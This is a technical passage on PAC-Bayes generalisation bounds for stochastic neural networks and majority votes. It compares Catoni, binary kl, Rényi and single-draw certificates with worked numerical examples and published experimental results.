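The limits on the posterior's average true error are as follows.

| Bound | Limit on the average true error |
|---|---|
| Squared difference (McAllester type) | 0.293 |
| Refined Pinsker | 0.302 |
| Binary kl | 0.280 |
| Catoni, λ = 100 | 0.341 |
| Catoni, λ = 388 | 0.269 |
| Catoni, λ = 1,000 | 0.303 |
| Catoni, best of 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 | 0.274 |

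The squared-difference bound is 0.2 + √(0.01714/2) ≈ 0.293. For Catoni's bound with λ = 388, the numerator is 1 − exp(−(77.6 + 10 + 3.0)/1,000) = 0.0866 and the denominator is 1 − exp(−0.388) = 0.3216. Their ratio is 0.269, the lowest value for any λ.

A user can claim 0.269 only if they chose λ = 388, or a value close to it, before seeing the data. Any λ between about 221 and 676 gives a limit below the kl certificate. Catoni's approximate formula gives λ = 403, which changes the limit by less than 0.0001. The last row of the table divides δ among five values of λ, and the resulting limit is still below the kl certificate.

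No other convex gap function can improve on 0.269 here. Foong and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, show that, for a fixed learning algorithm and dataset, the tightest bound obtainable from the general theorem of Germain and colleagues is one that Catoni considered. The kl certificate is 0.011 above 0.269 because of its log(2√n) term. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) replaces 2√n with 2 + √(2n), which here would reduce 63.2 to 46.7 and lower the kl certificate by less than 0.001.

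Minimising the version of Catoni's bound that holds for all λ should give the kl certificate, so this calculation can be used to check a computer program. Here the minimum is 0.2804, at λ = 444.

García-Pérez and colleagues also improve the refined Pinsker formula. The derivative of kl(q,t) with respect to t is (t − q)/(t(1 − t)). Between q and p, t is at most p and 1 − t is at most 1 − q, so integrating gives

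kl(q,p) ≥ (p − q)²/( 2p(1 − q) ).

The extra factor 1 − q tightens the bound whenever the training error is positive. Solving for p gives an explicit limit of 0.289 in the example, lower than the limits from both Pinsker forms in the table.

All the explicit formulas derived from the kl bound hold on every sample where the kl bound holds, so a user may compute several and report the lowest without changing δ. For this reason, *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) uses the minimum of two such formulas as its training objective.

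### The log-density ratio of a Gaussian draw

For a single draw, the log-density ratio at h = w + u is KL(Q,P) plus the noise term u·(w − v)/σ². The noise term is a weighted sum of independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance σ², so it is normal with mean 0 and variance

σ²‖w − v‖²/σ⁴ = ‖w − v‖²/σ² = 2 KL(Q,P).

*Distribution of the log-density ratio:* if Q and P are Gaussians with the same spherical covariance, then for h drawn from Q,

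log (dQ/dP)(h) is normal with mean KL(Q,P) and variance 2 KL(Q,P).

The number of weights does not appear because only the component of the noise along the line between the two centres changes the ratio.

The same law is well known in differential privacy, where the log-density ratio is called the privacy loss. Steinke (2022) proves it for one dimension in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, and *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2018) states it for vectors.

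If h comes from the prior instead, the same calculation gives a normal variable with mean −KL(Q,P) and the same variance. This leads directly to the Rényi divergence. For a normal variable X with mean m and variance s², the average of exp(αX) is exp(αm + α²s²/2). Hence

E_P[(dQ/dP)^α] = exp( −α KL(Q,P) + α² KL(Q,P) ),

and taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives D_α(Q,P) = α KL(Q,P).

The formula with u is a safer way to compute the ratio than subtracting the squared distances from h to the two centres. With a million weights, each squared distance is about a million times σ², but their difference is typically only 20σ², so single-precision arithmetic can lose part of it to rounding.

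### Certificates for one draw

With a divergence of 10, the log-density ratio has mean 10 and standard deviation √20 ≈ 4.47. The next table assumes a training error of 0.2 for every draw.

| Position in the distribution | Log-density ratio | Single-draw kl bound | Catoni's single-draw bound, λ = 388 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 1.1 | 0.254 | 0.244 |
| 1 below | 5.5 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
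| Mean | 10.0 | 0.280 | 0.269 |
| 1 above | 14.5 | 0.291 | 0.282 |
| 2 above | 18.9 | 0.301 | 0.295 |

About 95% of draws fall between the first and last rows. At equal training error, half of the draws have a lower certificate than the expectation form and half have a higher one. In practice, the training error also varies from draw to draw. A network with a certificate of 0.254 is not necessarily better than one with a certificate of 0.301, because the lower number may only reflect the direction of the sampled noise. If the user draws again to get a lower certificate, the correction for several draws applies.

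The Rényi bound has the same penalty for every draw. At order 2 the divergence is 20 and the other terms total 15.2, so the right side of the bound is 0.0352 and the limit is 0.319. At order 1.5 the divergence falls to 15 and the other terms rise to 18.9, so the limit is 0.316. The best order for this divergence, 1.61, also gives 0.316 after rounding.

The single-draw kl bound is worse than the Rényi bound at order 1.5 only when the log-density ratio exceeds 26.8, which is 3.7 standard deviations above its mean. This happens in about one in 11,000 draws, so in this example the log-density ratio is nearly always the better choice for a certificate computed after training.

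### Estimating the average training error

The calculation for the expectation form used the exact average training error E_Q[r]. For a finite set of hypotheses, this is a weighted sum. Some continuous posteriors also have a formula for it. Bastian and colleagues describe one, due to Zantedeschi and co-authors, for Dirichlet distributions over majority votes. For a neural network with Gaussian weights, the user usually can't compute the average exactly and has to estimate it by drawing networks from the posterior. This Monte Carlo estimate needs its own confidence term.

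Suppose the user draws m networks independently and finds an average training error of r̂. Given the sample and the posterior, the m training errors are independent numbers between 0 and 1 with expectation E_Q[r]. The Chernoff bound then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws,

kl( r̂, E_Q[r] ) ≤ log(2/δ′)/m.

A first inversion turns this into an upper limit on E_Q[r], and a second turns that limit into a certificate. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* gives the combined formula.

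*The kl certificate with a Monte Carlo estimate:* with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′ over the sample and the m draws,

E_Q[R] ≤ kl⁻¹( kl⁻¹( r̂, log(2/δ′)/m ), (KL(Q,P) + log(2√n/δ))/n ).

The combination is valid because kl⁻¹ increases with its first argument, so replacing the average training error with an upper limit can only raise the result. To keep the total failure probability at 0.05, the example now uses δ = 0.04 and δ′ = 0.01.

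| Number of draws m | Limit on the average training error | Limit on the average true error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.348 | 0.440 |
| 1,000 | 0.243 | 0.328 |
| 10,000 | 0.213 | 0.296 |
| 150,000 | 0.203 | 0.285 |
| Exact average, δ = 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.280 |

*Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* used 150,000 draws, as did García-Pérez and colleagues, which requires 150 million predictions on 1,000 examples. The single-draw form needs only one pass through the examples, because r(h) for the drawn network is an exact count. Viallard and colleagues used 400 draws for the average and divided δ equally between the two steps. Those settings would give a limit of 0.351 in this example, well above the usual range for a single draw. A comparison between the two forms can therefore depend heavily on how many networks the user drew.

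The Monte Carlo term often overstates the sampling error. If the sampled networks all have training errors close to 0.2, the average of those errors is a much more accurate estimate than the table suggests, but the Chernoff bound must also hold for posteriors whose networks have training errors of either 0 or 1.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler correction. *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems* (2026) uses it to add a margin proportional to √(log(2/δ′)/(2m)) to its estimate of an average control cost. For an error between 0 and 1 and m = 150,000, the margin would be 0.0042, compared with 0.0034 from the kl inversion. When r̂ is 0.01, Hoeffding's margin stays the same, but the kl margin falls to about 0.0009.

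*Certifying Whether to Adapt* (2026) warns against treating the losses of m networks on n examples as mn independent values. One network's losses on different examples all depend on the same weights, so 100 networks give only 100 independent values. With 1,000 examples, the mistake would give a limit of 0.204 on the average training error instead of the correct 0.348. Drawing a fresh network for every prediction would make all 100,000 losses independent, but it would require generating 100,000 sets of weights.

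The other mistake is to reuse the draws that guided training. An optimiser can fit the posterior to the noise in those draws, which makes the estimated training error too low. Fixing the final posterior first and then evaluating it on new draws avoids this problem. The PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior at once, but the Monte Carlo bound holds only for a posterior that does not depend on the evaluation draws.

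### How the ranking changes

The next table varies the sample size, the divergence and the training error. Catoni's bound uses the best λ in each row. The range for one draw again covers two standard deviations on either side of the mean, and the average training error is exact.

| n | KL | Training error | Squared difference | Binary kl | Catoni, best λ | kl bound for one draw | Rényi, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
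| 1,000 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.293 | 0.280 | 0.269 | 0.254 to 0.301 | 0.319 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.113 | 0.058 | 0.051 | 0.043 to 0.070 | 0.081 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.431 | 0.418 | 0.413 | 0.384 to 0.448 | 0.518 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.2099 | 0.2080 | 0.2065 | 0.2058 to 0.2096 | 0.2111 |

The training error has the largest effect on the squared-difference bound. At a training error of 0.02, that bound is almost twice the kl bound and even exceeds the Rényi bound, which is tighter at low error rates because it uses the binary kl. The best λ for Catoni's bound rises from 388 to about 975, so a larger λ suits a user who expects few mistakes.

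A larger divergence brings the kl and Catoni bounds closer together and makes the Rényi bound at order 2 much worse. With KL = 100, the best order is 1.19, which gives a limit of 0.462, compared with 0.518 at order 2.

More data lowers every bound towards the training error. With 100,000 examples, the kl and Catoni bounds differ by 0.0015, although Catoni's margin is still 18% smaller. This row keeps the training error and the divergence fixed, whereas a larger sample would normally change both. Alquier notes that users cannot tell from a certificate such as 0.12 whether a larger sample would improve it or whether it is the best possible with the given set of predictors.

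The best explicit formula also changes from row to row. García-Pérez and colleagues found that three formulas cover all combinations of training error and penalty. Their formula with the factor 1 − q is best in the first and last rows. In the second row, q + b + √(2qb) is best and gives 0.063, and in the third, the squared-difference bound is best. None of them gives a smaller value than the numerical inverse of kl.

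For a single draw, the standard deviation of the log-density ratio grows with the square root of the divergence, so it falls from 45% of the mean at KL = 10 to 2% at KL = 5,000. In the earlier case with n = 60,000, a divergence of 5,000 and a training error of 0.10, the single-draw kl certificate ranges only from 0.259 to 0.267.

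## What computed certificates have shown

For many years, the error bounds computed for neural networks were vacuous, meaning they allowed an error of 100%. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy published the first useful bounds for networks of realistic size, in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They trained a network in the usual way, placed a Gaussian around its weights, and adjusted the Gaussian to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. On a two-class version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one network with about 470,000 weights had a certificate of 16% and a test error of about 3%.

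The earlier certificates used the expectation form of the bound, so they covered a network that draws new weights for every prediction. Later experiments compared them with single-draw certificates.

### Four single-draw bounds on image classifiers

Viallard and colleagues used the image collections MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). They divided each training set in half and trained the priors on the first half, using the weights after each pass through the data as the centre of a candidate Gaussian prior. They chose the candidate with the lowest error on the second half, and added the logarithm of the number of candidates to the penalty. They then used the second half again to train the posterior and evaluate the bound.

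The prior and posterior had the same variance σ² in every direction. Four values of σ², two learning rates (training step sizes) and the three datasets gave 24 settings. In each setting, they trained a separate posterior on each of four single-draw bounds: the kl bound with the log-density ratio, Blanchard and Fleuret's bound, Catoni's bound, and the Rényi bound with α = 2. They drew 400 networks from each posterior and averaged the results.

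For comparison, they also calculated the expectation-form certificate for the posterior trained on the Rényi bound, using the 400 draws to estimate the posterior's average training error. Some of the results for σ² = 10⁻⁵ are below.

| Dataset, learning rate | kl, log-density ratio | Blanchard and Fleuret | Catoni | Rényi | Expectation form, 400 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10⁻⁴ | 25.4% | 25.5% | 30.4% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
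| MNIST, 10⁻⁶ | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10⁻⁶ | 12.3% | 12.4% | 12.9% | 11.2% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 10⁻⁴ | 68.8% | 68.9% | 67.9% | 30.2% | 36.8% |

The Rényi bound gave the lowest average certificate in 20 of the 24 settings. The networks' test errors differed much less than their certificates. On CIFAR-10 with σ² = 10⁻³ and the higher learning rate, all four methods produced networks with a test error between 29.5% and 29.6%, but the certificate was 30.7% with the Rényi bound, 41.2% with Blanchard and Fleuret's, and 43.4% with Catoni's.

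The earlier calculations compared the bounds on the same posterior, and the Rényi bound was nearly always the weaker one. Here each bound was computed on a posterior trained with that bound as the objective, so these results do not necessarily contradict the earlier ones.

### Why the log-density ratio became so large

On MNIST with the higher learning rate, the log-density ratio for Catoni's bound averaged 7,633 at σ² = 10⁻⁵. In the same setting, the posterior trained on the Rényi bound had a KL divergence of 1.1. Viallard and colleagues attribute the large ratio to the sampled noise in the training objective, which the Rényi divergence avoids.

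The penalty is high because training has moved the centre of the posterior far from the prior. Drawing another network from the final posterior would hardly change it. For a divergence of 7,633, the formula √(2 KL(Q,P)) gives a standard deviation of 124, and the observed value across the 400 networks was 125. At the lower learning rate, the kl version had a mean of 46 and a standard deviation of 10, where the formula gives 9.6.

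A rough calculation shows how noise that averages zero can do this. Viallard and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, however small the gradient. When noise dominates the gradient, each weight makes a random walk, with only a weak pull back towards the prior. The two effects balance when the squared distance from the prior, per weight, is about half the learning rate times σ. The KL divergence divides this squared distance by 2σ², so it grows in proportion to 1/σ. Lowering σ² by a factor of ten should then multiply the log-density ratio by √10, or about 3.16.

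| σ² | Average log-density ratio (Catoni's bound, MNIST) | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 771 | |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2,424 | × 3.14 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 7,633 | × 3.15 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 23,719 | × 3.11 |

The experiment therefore shows that the Rényi bound is the better training objective, but not that it gives the better certificate once the posterior is trained. On MNIST with σ² = 10⁻⁵ and the lower learning rate, training on the Rényi bound and then computing the certificate with the log-density ratio would lower the certificate from 1.48% to about 1.38%.

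Catoni's bound was also at a disadvantage because λ/n was limited to powers of ten from 0.001 to 1,000. For the 30.4% certificate in the table, the best value was about 3.5, which would have given the same posterior a certificate of about 26%.

### What the comparison with the average shows

Viallard and colleagues conclude that the single-draw certificate is tighter than the expectation-form one, and attribute the difference to the sampling needed to estimate the average error. Their MNIST results at the lower learning rate support this explanation. The average training error over 400 networks was 1.07%. Allowing for the error of a 400-draw estimate raises this to 3.36%, and the PAC-Bayes bound then raises it to 3.89%. With the exact average, the certificate would be about 1.38%. With 150,000 draws, the number used in some other studies, it would be about 1.48%, the same as the Rényi certificate.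 The single-draw form saves much computation here, but it is not inherently tighter.

At the lower learning rate, the posterior also barely moved from the prior (KL divergence 0.004), so the second half of the data served almost entirely as a test set for a network trained on the first half. The error on the second half was 1.07%, higher than the test error of 0.81%, which is unusual for data a network has learned from. An ordinary Chernoff bound for ten candidate networks on 30,000 fresh images would give an upper limit of 1.28%, lower than any of the PAC-Bayes certificates.

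At the higher learning rate, training on the second half did lower the Rényi certificate, to 1.08%, which is also below the limit from the ordinary test. But most of the learning still happened while training the prior.

Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2024) varied the share of data used for the prior from none to 90% in the journal version of the study, *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at the lower learning rate, an equal split worked well, because a smaller share gave a worse prior and a larger one left too few examples for the bound. At the higher learning rate, the bounds with the log-density ratio rose as the prior's share grew, because their large penalty was divided by fewer examples.

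### Older certificates for a majority vote

A majority vote weighted by the posterior is already deterministic. Researchers long certified it with inequalities that relate its error to the average error of the hypotheses, called voters here.

For a given example, let W be the total weight of the voters that are wrong. The vote can be wrong only if W is at least one half. The average of W over examples is E_Q[R], the true error of the Gibbs predictor, so Markov's inequality gives

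error of the vote ≤ 2 E_Q[R].

This factor-two bound does not account for the main reason for voting, which is that voters can correct one another's mistakes. If many voters are each wrong 30% of the time but on different examples, the vote may be nearly perfect, yet the bound on its error is 60%.

Applying Markov's inequality to W² takes some of this into account. The average of W² is the joint error e, the probability that two voters drawn independently from Q are both wrong, so the second-order bound on the vote's error is 4e.

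The C-bound also uses the disagreement d, the probability that the two voters give different answers. With two classes, the vote's margin is M = 1 − 2W, the weight of the correct voters minus that of the wrong ones. Its average is 1 − 2E_Q[R], and the average of M² is 1 − 2d. The vote can be wrong only if M is 0 or less. When the average margin is positive, the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality limits the probability of this from the mean and variance of M:

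error of the vote ≤ 1 − (1 − 2E_Q[R])² / (1 − 2d).

Here are the three bounds for voters with an average error of 0.30:

| Disagreement d | Joint error e | Factor two | Second order | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 |

The last row corresponds to independent mistakes. Bastian and colleagues note that the C-bound is the lowest of the three bounds when the disagreement is at least as large as the average error, and that the factor-two bound is the lowest otherwise. Germain and colleagues analysed the C-bound in detail in 2015 and based a learning algorithm on it.

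Turning any of these inequalities into a certificate requires replacing the true averages with PAC-Bayes bounds. For pairs of voters, this doubles the KL divergence, because the prior and posterior are distributions over pairs. The binomial bound limits the vote's error to twice the probability that at least half of N voters drawn from Q are wrong. A large N makes this bound follow the vote more closely, but it multiplies the KL divergence by N.

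### Drawing a whole vote

Bastian and colleagues avoid these inequalities by drawing one full list of voting weights and keeping the resulting vote. They compared their single-draw certificates with those for the stochastic majority vote of Zantedeschi and colleagues, which draws a new list for every prediction, and for three of the older methods.

The experiments used nine datasets with two classes and six with more. For two classes, the voters were decision stumps, which compare one feature with a threshold. For more classes, they were the trees of random forests. Each method minimised its own bound on 80% of the data, and the remaining 20% provided the test error. The Rényi bound had α = 1.5. The certificates below are averages over ten runs with δ = 0.05.

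| Method | MNIST | Adult | Splice | Haberman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor two | 47.16% | 46.93% | 54.67% | 75.73% |
| Second order | 44.81% | 53.27% | 63.65% | 110.58% |
| Binomial, N = 100 | 30.78% | 41.04% | 46.40% | 80.36% |
| Stochastic vote | 15.94% | 24.82% | 32.07% | 42.17% |
| One drawn vote, log-density ratio | 16.04% | 26.79% | 29.25% | 51.45% |
| One drawn vote, Rényi | 16.60% | 27.32% | 31.72% | 54.77% |

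On MNIST, using one fixed vote instead of drawing a new one for every prediction raises the certificate by only 0.10 percentage points with the log-density ratio. Both certificates are about a third of the factor-two certificate. The second-order method's vote had a test error of 14.34%, compared with 14.80% for the drawn vote, but its certificate was almost three times as high.

Haberman is a medical dataset with only 306 patients, about 245 of them in the training set. The certificate for the fixed vote was 9.3 percentage points higher than for the stochastic vote, and its standard deviation over the ten runs was 7.68 points, compared with 0.84. With so few examples, one extra unit in the log-density ratio raises the certificate by about 0.4 points. If the training error were 25%, the certificate would be about 36% even with a log-density ratio of 0.

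A drawn vote had a lower certificate than the stochastic vote on only one dataset, the DNA-sequence dataset Splice. The stochastic vote's certificate had a standard deviation of 22.65 points across the ten runs there, so training probably failed in some of them, and the result is weak evidence for the single-draw form.

The log-density ratio gave a lower certificate than the Rényi bound on all 15 datasets, the opposite of the result for neural networks. A vote has far fewer weights than a neural network, so noise in training does less damage. Bastian and colleagues still found the log-density ratio harder to optimise. On a mushroom dataset, training took 455 seconds with the log-density ratio and 129 seconds with the Rényi bound.

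The single-draw methods were usually faster than the stochastic vote because they evaluate only one vote per training step. On the Adult dataset, training took 438 seconds with the Rényi bound and 1,795 seconds with the stochastic vote's exact formula.

### A low certificate for a poor vote

The Adult dataset contains census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Both single-draw methods had a test error of 24.07% on it, with a standard deviation of 0.00 over ten runs. About 24% of the people in it earn more than $50,000, so these votes almost certainly predicted "no" for everyone.

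The binomial method found a much better vote, with a test error of 16.21%, but its certificate was 41.04%. A user who chose by certificate would have picked a useless classifier. The certificates were correct, but a limit of 26.79% is not very informative on a task where ignoring the input gives an error of 24%. Comparing each certificate with that 24% would have revealed the problem.

### One certificate for two votes

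For the datasets with more than two classes, including MNIST, the single-draw certificate bounds the average true error of two votes rather than the error of one. Bastian and colleagues split the training data in half, used each half to learn the voters and the prior for the other, and drew one vote for each half.

The two votes have an average error of at most 16.04%, so one could in principle have an error of 32% if the other were perfect. Picking one of the two at random for each input gives exactly the average error, but makes the predictor random again.

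A better solution comes from the proof, which first bounds each vote separately, with failure probability δ/2, and then combines the two bounds using the convexity of kl. On any sample where both separate bounds hold, the user can quote a limit for each vote without changing δ. If the two halves give similar training errors and log-density ratios, each limit is close to the combined one.

### Certifying the centre of the posterior

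Most users of a neural network want to keep the trained weights without adding noise. These weights are the centre w of a Gaussian posterior, and neither form of the bound covers them directly. Viallard and colleagues describe several earlier ways to get from the average error to the error at the centre.

For linear classifiers drawn from a Gaussian, the error of the central classifier is at most twice the average error. The score of a drawn classifier is distributed symmetrically around the central score, so if the central classifier mislabels an input, at least half of the draws mislabel it too. Langford and Shawe-Taylor used this symmetry in 2002.

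For deeper networks, Neyshabur et al. (2018) and others instead limit how much the noise can change the output. The predicted label stays the same if the noise changes each class score by at most half the gap between the two highest scores. The certificate must count inputs whose gap is too small for this guarantee as possible mistakes. Limits that hold for every input are often too large to be useful.

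A smooth loss allows another argument. Suppose the true error, measured with such a loss, curves downwards by at most β in any direction. Then for noise u,

R(w + u) ≥ R(w) + (gradient of R at w)·u − β‖u‖²/2.

The gradient term averages to 0, and ‖u‖² averages to dσ² for d weights. Hence

R(w) ≤ E_Q[R] + βdσ²/2.

With a million weights and σ = 0.05, the added term is 1,250β, so β must be below 0.000008 to keep it under 0.01. A smaller σ reduces this term but increases the KL divergence. A single limit on the curvature in all directions is also loose, because the average depends only on the sum of the curvatures. The inequality does not apply to the ordinary classification loss, which jumps between 0 and 1.

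### Choosing the complexity measure

Researchers have proposed many quantities, such as the length of the weight vector or its distance from the starting point, to explain why some networks generalise better than others. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* shows how to put a quantity the user chooses into a single-draw bound.

Let μ(h,S) be any such measure, and let the posterior have a density proportional to exp(−μ(h,S)) relative to the prior. Its log-density ratio is −μ(h,S) − log Z, where Z = E_P[exp(−μ(h,S))]. The user usually cannot compute Z, but one extra draw h′ from the prior gives a limit on it. By Markov's inequality, exp(−μ(h′,S)) is at most 2Z/δ with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Substituting this into the basic single-draw inequality, also with failure probability δ/2, gives

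φ(h,S) ≤ μ(h′,S) − μ(h,S) + log(4ξ/δ²).

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and both draws. For example, let μ(h,S) = 20 r(h), with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. If the hypothesis drawn from the prior has a training error of 0.50 and the one drawn from the posterior has 0.10, the difference in μ is 8. With the binary kl as the gap function, the bound then says that the true error is at most 0.169.

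Although μ measures complexity, a higher μ(h,S) lowers the right side. This is possible because the posterior rarely draws hypotheses with a high μ, and the probability of failure covers the cases in which it does. The paper points out that the user can adapt μ to the hypotheses and the task. The remaining difficulty is sampling from the posterior, since the guarantee applies only to a network actually drawn from it.

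### Larger networks

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) reports that most bounds are vacuous for medium-sized and large networks or apply only to a modified version of the model.

It takes a different route, which starts from a simpler surrogate model that behaves like the network of interest. The network can make a mistake only if the surrogate also makes one or the two give different answers. For the ordinary classification loss, therefore,

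error of the network ≤ error of the surrogate + probability that the two disagree.

If the surrogate has a certificate of 10% and its disagreement with the original network is at most 3%, the original network has an error of at most 13%. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so the user can estimate it on many inputs. The probability that at least one of these two limits fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities.

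The surrogate can come from PAC-Bayes theory or from a compressed version of the model or the sample. A single-draw bound can therefore help certify the noise-free network at the centre of the posterior. A user can certify one noisy network, measure how often it disagrees with the noise-free one, and add the bounds on error and disagreement. The resulting certificate is useful only if the surrogate agrees with the original on nearly all inputs, because the disagreement term is otherwise too large.

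### How often certificates fail

None of these experiments measured how often a certificate is false. Researchers would need many independent samples from the same distribution to measure this, and the true error of every hypothesis they draw. Viallard and colleagues drew 400 networks per posterior, but networks from the same posterior share one training sample. If that sample were unrepresentative, all 400 certificates could be false. Bastian and colleagues reused the same datasets in their ten runs, so those runs did not provide independent samples either.

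Even ten independent runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 such runs. A test set also gives only an estimate of the true error. With 10,000 test images and an error of 1%, this estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, which matters when a certificate is within a few tenths of a point of the test error.

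Simulated data would solve both problems, because the researcher knows the distribution and can generate as many samples as needed. But correct certificates fail so rarely that a simulation may show no failures. For one fixed hypothesis with a true error of 0.20 and a sample of 1,000, the kl bound with δ = 0.05 gives a false upper limit only if the hypothesis makes at most 153 mistakes, which happens less than once in 10,000 samples. A faulty calculation could raise this failure rate a hundredfold and still keep it below the permitted 5%.
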